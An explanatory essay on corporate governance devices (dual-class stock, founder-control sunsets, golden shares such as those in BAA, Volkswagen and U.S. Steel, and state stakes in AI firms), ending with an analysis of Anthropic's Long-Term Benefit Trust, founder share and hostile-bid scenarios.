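Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. These were about 6% of listed companies, and their insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Because the two percentages differed, the economists could estimate their effects separately. As the diversion formula predicts, companies were worth more relative to their assets when insiders had more of the economic rights, and less when insiders had more of the votes.

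However, founders who expect to take large private benefits may be keener to keep the votes, and then a company's low value would reflect the founder as much as the share structure. Gompers and colleagues tried to deal with this by using facts that predict dual-class status but should not otherwise affect value, such as whether the company was named after a person when it listed. The estimates were about the same size but statistically weaker, so the causal claim is plausible but not settled.

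Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list of companies to examine where the lost value might go. As the gap between insiders' votes and their economic rights widened, chief executives earned more, and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Capital spending added less to shareholder value, and investors valued each extra dollar of the company's cash less. For a public fund that owns shares, the cash finding matters most, because it suggests that investors expect never to receive some of the money. These comparisons are among dual-class companies, so they show the danger of a wide gap more than the danger of having two classes.

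The effects of dual-class shares also seem to depend on the company's age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies were on average worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. The gap between the controller's votes and economic rights also tended to grow over that time. In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), Kim and Michaely used voting data from 1971 to 2015 and found that older dual-class companies fell behind their single-class peers in profit margins, innovation and labor productivity, while young ones did at least as well.

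Stock market returns look more favorable to founder control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures from Jay Ritter's database of new listings. Among technology companies listed since 1980, those with dual-class shares had three-year returns about 19 percentage points higher than comparable stocks, while returns for those with a single class were 2.4 points lower than comparable stocks. The structure has also become more common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one share class, as did 41% of all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

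The 19 points are not a reliable measure of the benefit of founder control. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on terms that investors would refuse anyone else, so the dual-class group may contain better companies. Buyers who expect a founder to waste money also pay less for the shares, so their later returns can be normal even if the founder does waste it. And three years is too short to pick up the decline that the studies of older companies found. Ritter's figures are good evidence that buyers of these stocks are not generally fooled, but weak evidence about founders who have been in charge for 20 years.

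### Should founder control expire?

Bebchuk and Kastiel argued against permanent control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists. But industries change, founders age, and the skills that built a company may not suit it decades later. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom at 93 while courts considered his mental capacity. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, which increases their incentive to take private benefits.

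Bebchuk and Kastiel don't think founders can be trusted to give up control once it becomes harmful. Suppose that moving to one vote per share would make a company worth $10 billion more. A founder with 10% of the economic rights would gain $1 billion, but would refuse if they personally valued control more than that. The other shareholders would miss out on $9 billion and couldn't overrule the founder. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that special voting rights expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

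The main argument for founder control is that some good projects look bad for years. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Goshen and Hamdani argue that an entrepreneur may see value in a plan that they cannot prove to investors. If investors could remove the entrepreneur halfway through, they might end the project before it paid off, so the entrepreneur might never start it. Meta's board makes a simpler version of this argument, that the company's share structure helps it focus on the long term.

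Meta's spending on AI shows why this disagreement is hard to resolve. The investors who proposed equal votes cited October 2025, when alarm about that spending reduced the company's market value by $214 billion, as evidence of a failure of accountability. A defender of founder control could argue from the same episode that Zuckerberg needs protection, since a chief executive without it might have cut the spending to please investors. Nobody knew at the time whether the money was wasted, because that depends on what the AI eventually earns.

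In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Fisch and Solomon object to sunsets with fixed dates. A date chosen at listing may fall in the middle of a valuable project, and a founder may behave badly in the last years before that date. They prefer sunsets triggered by events, such as the founder leaving or selling down, but these leave control with a founder who stays, keeps enough shares and does the job badly. The evidence on older companies favors a review at some point, and Bebchuk and Kastiel's extension vote would let a successful founder keep control. But outside shareholders would make that decision, and they have a financial reason to prefer a founder who gives less away.

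### What founder control does for a promise

A founder with a majority of the votes can stop any hostile bid. Nobody can take over Meta by buying shares on the market, because the shares Zuckerberg doesn't own carry only 39.2% of the votes. If he promised to spend part of the company's profits on the public, investors who disliked the plan could sell their shares or complain, but they could not replace him. Sharing wealth over decades is the kind of long project that Goshen and Hamdani want to protect.

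Founder control does not stop a merger that the founder wants. Pritchard's *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two companies could agree to an all-stock deal by the end of the year. Tesla has one vote per share and Musk owns about a fifth of the shares, so he would need support from many other shareholders to reach the required half of all shares. At SpaceX he can carry a shareholder vote alone, although special committees of both boards must first consider the deal. Huxiu's *SpaceX与特斯拉合并* (2026) cites a Barclays estimate that he would hold about 37% of the combined company and 56% of its votes. Anyone expecting a gift of SpaceX stock would then also depend on Tesla's performance, without having had a say in the merger.

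The terms of a SpaceX-Tesla merger could matter as much as the merger itself. If SpaceX overpaid for Tesla by $100 billion, Musk would lose about $48 billion through his SpaceX stake and get back about $20 billion through his Tesla stake, so on those figures alone he should want a low price. The Motley Fool suggests that a high price could bring him more Tesla shares under his pay package, which would weaken that incentive. Mullick (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* that he could gain the 56% without triggering the package's $1 trillion payout.

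Class B shares do not oblige their owner to give anything away. Musk would keep the same voting rights if he abandoned his pledge of SpaceX shares. Other shareholders would have trouble challenging even a misuse of the company's own money. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws require shareholders to hold 3% of the stock, alone or together, before they can bring a derivative suit. That is about $53 billion of stock at the planned offering price of $135 a share. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, $2 million of stock is enough to bring a suit over the balancing duty.

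Ordinary dual-class shares can discourage a founder from keeping a promise to give away stock, because doing so may mean losing control of the company. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. If he gave that much of his present stake to independent charities and the shares became Class A, he would have little more than 1% of the votes. In 2016 Facebook proposed a class of nonvoting stock that would have let him give away most of his wealth and keep control, but shareholders sued and the company dropped the plan the next year.

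A founder can get around the conflict by moving shares to a philanthropic organization while keeping the power to vote them and decide when to sell. CZI Holdings, part of the couple's philanthropic Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, has 109 million Class B shares. Meta lists Zuckerberg as having sole power to vote and sell them, because his trust owns CZI Holdings. If CZI Holdings sold them all to the public, he would still have about 50.2% of the votes. He also votes 639,000 Class A shares held by the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organization, though he has no financial interest in them.

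Founders who are guaranteed a fixed percentage of the vote don't need to hold on to all their stock to keep control. Palantir's founders could give away about 70 million of their 170 million shares without changing their combined vote, assuming all their remaining shares count toward the 100 million threshold. This makes it easier for them to give stock away, but it also leaves them with less to lose if the company's value later declines. A charity that received the shares would have more reason to worry after the gift than before it that the founders might divert value from the company.

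A company could write its promise into the charter and require a large majority to change it, but the threshold would have to exceed the founder's share of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, Zuckerberg could approve an amendment alone once the board had proposed it. A two-thirds rule would force him to find about another 6% of the votes, but it would not restrain Musk, who has about 82%. Requiring a separate vote of outside shareholders would stop the founder from acting alone, but those shareholders would save money by agreeing to cancel the promise. The charter would therefore have to require consent from someone who gains nothing from the cancellation.

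## Golden shares and single-share vetoes

A golden share can give an outsider a veto over specified decisions, such as a sale of the company. It is a single share or tiny stake, and it usually carries little or no claim on the company's money. Governments have used golden shares since the 1980s, mainly in companies they were privatizing. Some private companies now give a similar share to a foundation that protects their purpose.

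### How the veto works

To create a golden share, a company adds a new class of stock to its charter, issues one share of it to the chosen guardian, and lists the decisions that need the guardian's written consent. A company that had promised a tenth of its profits to a public fund might list any change to that promise, a merger, a sale of its main assets, and a winding-up. The board and the shareholders would still have to approve these decisions in the ordinary way, but the guardian could block any of them by refusing consent, even if every other shareholder wanted it.

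The list of actions the guardian can veto must also include changes to the guardian's own rights. Delaware's class vote helps if the company tries to amend those rights directly, but a merger can leave shareholders with stock in a company that has a different charter. Lawyers therefore extend the veto to changes made "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise," as in U.S. Steel's charter. In 1998 Delaware's Supreme Court relied on similar words in Avatex's charter when it gave preferred shareholders a vote on a merger that would have ended their special rights.

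A credible veto over cancelling a gift lowers what a company is worth to a bidder who plans to cancel it. In the earlier example, a rival won a company with one share, one vote by bidding 100 against the incumbent's 95, because it planned to cancel a gift worth 10. If a guardian would veto the cancellation, the shares are worth only 90 to the rival, and the incumbent wins. A more capable rival, who could raise the company's value to 120 before the gift, could bid up to 110 and would still win. The veto therefore protects the gift but not the managers, whereas giving the incumbent a majority of the votes would have protected both.

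### Britain, BAA and Volkswagen

Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state-owned companies in the 1980s. Golden shares were a compromise that gave the government a continuing say in how the new owners ran the companies (Fortune, 2025). By 2003, the British government had golden shares in the airport operator BAA and 24 other companies, The Independent reported in *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. The shares let the government block foreign takeovers and asset sales and determine the nationality of directors.

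A government can also choose not to use its veto. In 1989 Britain waived its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before the share was due to expire, and Ford bought the company. People who had counted on the share to keep Jaguar independent had no way to make the government use it.

The British government's golden share in BAA gave it a veto over winding up the company or selling an airport. The company's articles (the British equivalent of a charter) also stopped anyone from acquiring more than 15% of the voting shares. The European Commission challenged these rules, and *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003) reports that the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain. Britain had argued that the articles were a matter of private company law and did not affect access to the market, but the court held that they restricted the free movement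 of capital. Britain had not tried to justify the restriction on public-interest grounds, so the court did not consider whether those grounds could have justified it. According to European Sources Online, the government changed the rules in July 2004. Two years later, a group led by the Spanish builder Ferrovial bought BAA.

In a Spanish case it decided on the same day, the court said that a state may keep some influence over privatized companies that provide essential services, but it must use objective criteria that the companies know in advance, and anyone affected must be able to go to court. Spain required prior approval for big decisions at oil, electricity and telephone companies. This system failed the test, despite its ten-year time limit, because officials had very broad discretion and investors could not tell when they would refuse approval.

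Volkswagen's case involved a special law and a large block of ordinary shares. The 1960 German law that privatized the carmaker capped any shareholder's votes at 20%. It also raised the majority for important resolutions from 75% to 80%, so that a holder of 20% could block them. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each owned 20% at the time. Each could appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as it owned any shares.

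In *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), the European Court of Justice objected that these rules together gave the two governments more influence than their investment would normally give them. Germany said the law protected workers and small shareholders, but could not explain why protecting them required a permanent position for the state. Germany then repealed the voting cap and the guaranteed board seats but kept the 20% blocking minority. The Commission sued again, and in 2013 the court sided with Germany (DW, *Court backs special law*, 2013).

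The law probably helped keep Volkswagen independent. Just Auto described it as a barrier to Porsche's attempted takeover in 2008. The bid failed, perhaps partly because Porsche had borrowed heavily for it, and Volkswagen later bought Porsche. Unlike the holder of a typical golden share, Lower Saxony loses money if it blocks a deal that would have made Volkswagen more valuable.

### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

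In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the US government receive a golden share. The share was the government's first, according to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. The lawyer David Plotinsky told S&P Global that the share, known as Class G, would apparently carry no equity and serve only as the basis for appointing a director.

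The charter sets out ten groups of decisions that need written consent. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the full clause, which includes these:

| Decision that needs consent | When the veto ends |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter, the company's name or its Pittsburgh headquarters | No end date |
| Reducing or delaying scheduled investment | No end date |
| Making a material acquisition of an American competitor | No end date |
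| Selling steel for less than 85% of a published price index, on average over six months | No end date |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | June 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 2035 |

Some of these vetoes work more like orders. U.S. Steel needs consent to "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade cases, so in practice it must follow them. The price rule forbids deep discounts, which protects rival steelmakers as well as U.S. Steel's income.

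While Trump is president, the charter gives the veto to him by name, or to someone he designates. Under any other president, it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. A White House statement said the share belongs to "whoever the president is," but Associated Press pointed out in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) that this does not match the charter's wording. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump delegated the veto to William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to the board. Each keeps his role only while he works for the government, and Trump can replace either of them sooner.

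The administration used the share within three months. U.S. Steel had idled the last working blast furnace at Granite City in 2023, and in September 2025 it announced that the plant would also stop processing steel slabs, though it would keep paying the roughly 800 workers. According to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive to say that he would not allow this and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days. In a statement quoted by TribLive, the White House credited "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority," which suggests that Trump never had to formally refuse consent.

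U.S. Steel (2026) announced that it began to restart one of the plant's two blast furnaces in December 2025, and that by March 2026 the furnace was producing steel and the company had hired about 400 people to support it. The company attributed the restart to customer demand. The veto probably kept the plant running until demand recovered, but it gave the government no power to order a restart. After June 2027 the company will be free to close the plant.

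Granite City also shows how a guardian with no money at stake can behave. If keeping an unneeded plant open costs Nippon Steel $50 million a year, the president pays none of it and may gain votes in Illinois. John Campbell, a Harvard economist polled by the Kent Clark Center, expected the government's role to politicize decisions at U.S. Steel, as it had in Britain's nationalized industries. Steelworkers may reasonably think the share worked as intended, since keeping plants open was one of its stated purposes.

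This share would have difficulty passing the European court's test. The charter names the protected decisions but not the grounds for refusing them, and the full national security agreement behind the share had not been published when the Associated Press reported on it. A president could therefore refuse a merger for a reason unrelated to steel, or agree to it in return for a favor.

### China's 1% stakes

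The Chinese state has taken small stakes, which it calls special management shares, in technology companies. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which developed TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The social media company Weibo had made a similar deal the year before and also gave the state investor a veto over some content decisions and future fundraising. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the government was also taking 1% stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent.

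These stakes are worth little compared with the companies' total value, and a single director cannot outvote two others. The state's influence comes from the vetoes, from its director's presence in board discussions, and from the power of the investors' backers. One investor in the ByteDance stake was a fund backed by China's internet regulator, which can fine the company or shut down its apps. A board that disagrees with the state's director has to consider how the regulator might respond.

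The Chinese government invested in subsidiaries, so its formal rights may not cover the whole group. According to Techdirt, TikTok has suggested that the arrangement applies only to the business that runs Douyin, its Chinese sister app. American politicians were still alarmed, and Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges. A few months later, the U.S. government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel.

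The Chinese stakes give the state a say in what people can read and watch, and were not designed to share the companies' wealth. Anyone proposing a state golden share to protect a sharing commitment therefore has to consider what else the state could use it to demand.

### Steward-owned companies

A private guardian avoids some of these problems because it has no regulator or police force behind it. In a steward-owned company, the people who run the business have 99% of the votes and no economic rights, according to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes the model. An independent nonprofit has the other 1%, called the veto share. The nonprofit can block changes to the company's articles and other actions that would affect the principles of steward-ownership, such as a sale. Founders and investors can receive limited economic rights.

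Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to fight deforestation, adopted the model in 2018. Its owners had considered turning it into a nonprofit or setting up a foundation to own it, but according to Purpose Foundation's case study, neither offered the right mix of flexibility and security. Nobody now has economic rights in Ecosia, and its managers cannot sell it or pay themselves dividends.

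The people with 99% of Ecosia's votes can still decide how much to spend on salaries, offices and advertising before any money goes to trees. The veto holder has no say in those decisions unless they break the articles, so Ecosia's sharing commitment depends on the good faith of the voting majority. The veto share does stop the majority, or their successors, from profiting by selling the company.

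The Purpose Foundation holds veto shares in companies around the world, and a sister organization holds those in German companies. A three-person board manages the foundation. It shares power with an Entrepreneurs' Council, whose members represent the entrepreneurs in companies where the foundation has a veto. The foundation says it needs the council's consent to change the principles it protects.

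This makes it hard for three board members to rewrite the rules by themselves. It also gives the companies some power over the body that is supposed to restrain them. If enough of them wanted looser rules, they could elect council members who agreed, though one company among many would find that difficult. A guardian that oversees many companies is probably safer than one that a single company set up and pays for. But a small foundation that can stand up to a search engine might struggle in court against an AI company with thousands of times its budget.

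### Proposals for AI developers

Several American politicians and executives proposed in 2026 that the government own part of the leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each company give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The fund would pass its returns on to citizens. Quartz reported in July that the Trump administration was discussing such stakes. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

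Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers, and make annual payments to every American (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). The Hoover Institution notes that the government would also receive voting shares and board seats. The idea of public stakes has since spread. In November, *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that some Democrats saw potential in government stakes in private businesses, while others questioned how Trump had negotiated his deals.

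None of these is a golden share in the usual sense. R Street, a think tank that opposes them, uses the term for any partial government stake, but a 5% holding is mainly a claim on money. It carries a veto only if the charter adds one, and the government could hold it without any vote. The distinction matters because voting and economic rights carry different risks. A government that receives large dividends may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that Norway's oil investments have held back its action on climate change in this way. A golden share without economic rights would not create that incentive.

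A golden share would let the government bargain. R Street's best example is from 2015, when the French state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. It used the extra votes to block a resolution that would have kept one vote per share, and so secured double votes for itself. France had to buy those shares, whereas a golden share would have given it a veto for nothing. R Street fears that a government with similar influence over an AI company would use it to change what the models tell people. The American Action Forum adds that companies could also influence the government, by using their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

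These warnings are based mostly on ordinary shareholdings in telephone, aircraft and car companies, and R Street concedes that Airbus, one of its cases, succeeded in building competitive planes. Still, an AI company regularly needs things from the government, including contracts, export licenses and permits for data centers. A president who could also veto its mergers would have more bargaining power over the company.

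### Testing the veto on a sharing commitment

A veto works best against decisions that a company must make openly. A merger or charter amendment needs a board vote and formal documents, which gives the guardian a clear moment to refuse. U.S. Steel's charter voids any listed act taken without consent, so a court could undo it.

A list of forbidden company decisions does not stop an outsider from buying shares on the stock market, because the purchase needs no decision from the company. BAA's articles dealt with this by capping shareholdings at 15%. Without such a cap, a buyer could elect a new board, which could interpret the sharing clause as narrowly as its wording allowed.

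A veto also cannot by itself make a company pay. If the charter leaves donations to the board's discretion, the board can give nothing without needing anyone's consent. To avoid this problem, U.S. Steel's charter forbids the company to reduce or delay a schedule of investments. A sharing clause could do the same for payments set by a fixed formula with due dates. But the guardian would also need the right to sue for the money, because a court can undo a merger but has no transaction to undo when a payment is missed.

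The guardian also can't dismiss a chief executive who follows the letter of the clause but ignores its purpose. The U.S. Steel share comes with one board seat, which gives the government information but not control. A trustee share that elects most of the board, like Anthropic's, gives its holder much more power.

Slow diversion is even harder to stop. Suppose a guardian must approve any contract worth more than $100 million between an AI company and its founder's other businesses. The founder could split a $900 million order for computing power into ten contracts of $90 million each. A lower limit would catch them, but then the guardian would have to judge hundreds of prices for chips, electricity and office space. That takes expert staff, and a share with no dividends brings in no money to pay them. If the company pays instead, the guardian depends on the managers it is supposed to check.

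Because one holder decides, that holder is the obvious target for anyone who wants the commitment gone. In the bidding example, the rival could spend almost 5 on persuading the guardian to let it cancel the gift and still come out ahead. If the figures were in billions of dollars, that would be nearly $5 billion, far more than most foundations have. An outright bribe would be illegal, but a large grant to the foundation's other projects might not be, and a politician might accept a new factory in a state that matters to them. Such a deal would be harder to strike if the criteria for consent were published in advance and the intended recipients could challenge a decision to consent in court, much as the European court required of governments.

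## Anthropic's trustee share and founder share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that lets it choose most of the board, whereas the holder of a golden share can only veto decisions. A company owned by the founders holds another share, which carries a majority of the general vote. The present structure took effect when Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, 2026, and includes three classes of stock that have votes but no economic rights.

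| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders (one share) | All general matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |

Public investors buy Class A shares, which have economic rights and split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote.

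### The trust's four directors

Under Delaware's default rules, only the trust can remove its four directors without cause. The founders could use their majority to remove one for cause, such as serious misconduct, but the trust could then elect a successor.

Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they wanted Anthropic to give more away, they would have to elect directors who seemed likely to agree. Those directors would then have to judge the gift for themselves, because they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the trust. If they refused, the trust could replace them and try again. This is slower than giving an order, but it can influence decisions that a veto cannot. If a company misses a promised payment,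 for example, a guardian with a golden share has nothing to veto, while the trust could dismiss the directors who let it happen.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, this power was less direct. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the shares. The trust could then try to stop them through its directors. Notice is therefore useful only if the directors are willing to act on it or the trust has time to replace them.

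The trust's majority of four seats out of seven may be weaker than it appears. According to Zinner, who used the final prospectus, filling one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If someone outside the trust can withhold that approval, the trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

A vacancy can also leave the trust without the board majority it has a right to. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees first became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The next month Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats, and loops found it still empty on October 7, more than four months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei,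 break ties.

### The trustees

The trust has seats for five trustees, and one was vacant at the listing. Zinner reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Neither founders nor investors vote on who serves. A majority of the trustees could presumably remove a colleague by not renewing their term, so anyone who won over most trustees could eventually control the whole trust.

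Lichtenberg lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on defense and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

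*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is a serious criticism for anyone who wants the trustees to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. It matters less for a sharing commitment, because deciding how much a company can afford to give away, and whether the money does any good, is closer to the work Shah and Bernanke have done in their careers.

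The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Shah is the only one of the original five still serving, so the founders' influence on the membership is now mostly indirect.

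They still have a channel to the trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee that is told about new trustees before they are appointed. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors on such a committee. It exempts a "controlled company," and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Advance notice gives an executive a chance to object before the trustees vote, but not a veto.

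Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested," and there is no sign that the prospect of employment affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. But under the diversion formula, a trustee with no economic stake could be swayed by any private gain, including a future job, and the remaining trustees now know that such jobs exist. A ban on hiring former trustees for several years would reduce the temptation, though it might also put off good candidates.

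### The founder share

The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares exist. If there are *V* Class A votes, Class F has

*F* = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *V*,

or about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote. With 10 billion Class A shares, Class F would have about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 2 billion to buy a business or pay its staff, Class F would gain about 2.01 billion.

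Palantir's founder share adds enough votes to those from the founders' ordinary shares to reach a fixed total. Anthropic's founders get 50.1% of the general vote from Class F alone, and their ordinary shares add to that. Lichtenberg estimates that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and the seven founders' shares together would be about 10% of the company. They make up a larger part of the voting stock because Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold large stakes without general votes. With Class F and Class A combined, the founders have roughly 57% of the general vote if all seven vote the same way.

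The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Their own stakes gave them little protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

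A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three on a shareholder proposal. If Class A shareholders vote 60% in favor and 40% against, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes with 60%. Outside investors can therefore win votes they would normally lose when the founders disagree. A yes-or-no question can't end in a tie when all seven founders vote, but one departure or abstention makes a tie possible.

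Class F has no fixed end date. It ends after a 90-day period in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. As founders leave, each one who stays gains influence. If only three were left, any two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, could direct 50.1% of the vote.

Lichtenberg notes that a founder could sell or give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over Class F. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2% of Anthropic. Under the diversion formula, a controller with that stake would accept a loss to shareholders of up to $5 billion for a private gain of $10 million. The founders could not push such a deal through with shareholder votes alone, since the board oversees the company's contracts and the trust elects most of the board. Other shareholders therefore need the trust's oversight more as the founders' stake shrinks.

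### From the 2023 design to the listing

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. The trust's right to elect directors would grow in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, and would reach a majority of the board within four years. Because Anthropic considered the design experimental, it allowed large enough supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would rise as the trust gained power.

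The failsafe drew most of the early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had also not published the details. A trustee who knows that shareholders can abolish the trust may avoid provoking them, so the failsafe could weaken the trust even if no one uses it.

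AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found thresholds in an earlier version of the charter. One route required several separate approvals, including half of the oldest class of preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's share. These thresholds are high, but how hard they are to meet depends on who owns the stock. If a few large investors and the founders had most of the votes, they could reach 85% with little coordination.

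By October 2026, loops read the charter differently. Turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes, so shareholders could not use that clause to dismantle the trust on their own. Any power to do so had to be in the unpublished trust agreement, which governs the trustees. The trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might require it to appoint directors in certain ways. Loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements.

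The shareholders' power over the trust and the secrecy of its terms still drew attention as the listing approached. Fortune (2026) covered a paper that presented Anthropic's structure as a better model than OpenAI's. The key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, which Fortune called a "kill switch." Four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, Bilanz described the trust as opaque because its governing terms were still secret.

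The 2026 documents settled several of these points by showing investors how trustees are chosen, how long they serve and what they may not do. The filing also disclosed that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

The founder share also made it much harder for investors to revolt. As long as the founders agree among themselves, nobody can assemble a majority of the general vote without them. If the old 85% threshold applied to today's votes, reaching it would take Class F and about 70% of the Class A votes, so outside investors could not abolish the trust alone even if they all wanted to. Critics in 2023 worried mainly that investors would abolish the trust to make more money. The listing shifted the danger toward the founders, whom the trust is supposed to oversee, and toward their employees.

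### If a special share lapses

Anthropic has planned for the loss of both special shares. Once Class F is gone, the board will become staggered, with three groups of directors whose three-year terms end in different years. Companies used to adopt staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect the whole board every year.

A staggered board can also slow a good controller. Unless the charter preserves the trust's right to remove its directors at any time, the trust might have to wait up to three years to replace one who has stopped doing the job properly.

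Class T has no expiration date, but the filing covers what would happen if the class ceased to exist or passed to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if the new holder had no duty to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, KSL reported. Those provisions are a weak safeguard for a sharing commitment because they do not require the board to give anything away.

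The possible outcomes are easiest to compare if the trust's four seats would return to the general vote when Class T ended:

| | Class T in force | Class T gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Class F in force** | The trust elects four directors and the founders elect three | The founders elect all seven |
| **Class F gone** | The trust elects four directors and Class A shareholders elect three, in stages | Class A shareholders elect all seven, in stages |

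The order in which the shares lapse therefore matters. If the founder share lapses first, the trust becomes the most powerful body at Anthropic and investors gain a minority of the board seats. If the trustee share lapses first, the founders choose every director. An outside buyer could take over by winning board elections only if both shares had lapsed, and the staggered board would still delay the buyer.

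### A hostile bid

Suppose a rival offers to buy Anthropic at the listing price of $83 a share, and everyone except the founders accepts. Amazon and Google would sell nonvoting shares, but these generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The rival would spend more than $1.2 trillion and own about 90% of the company, but it would have about 45% of the general vote and could not elect any directors.

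A merger would also fail. Delaware law normally requires the board to approve one before shareholders vote on it, and the bidder would control neither the board nor a majority of the votes. In the bidding model, whoever values control most wins it, but here the holders of control don't have to sell at any price.

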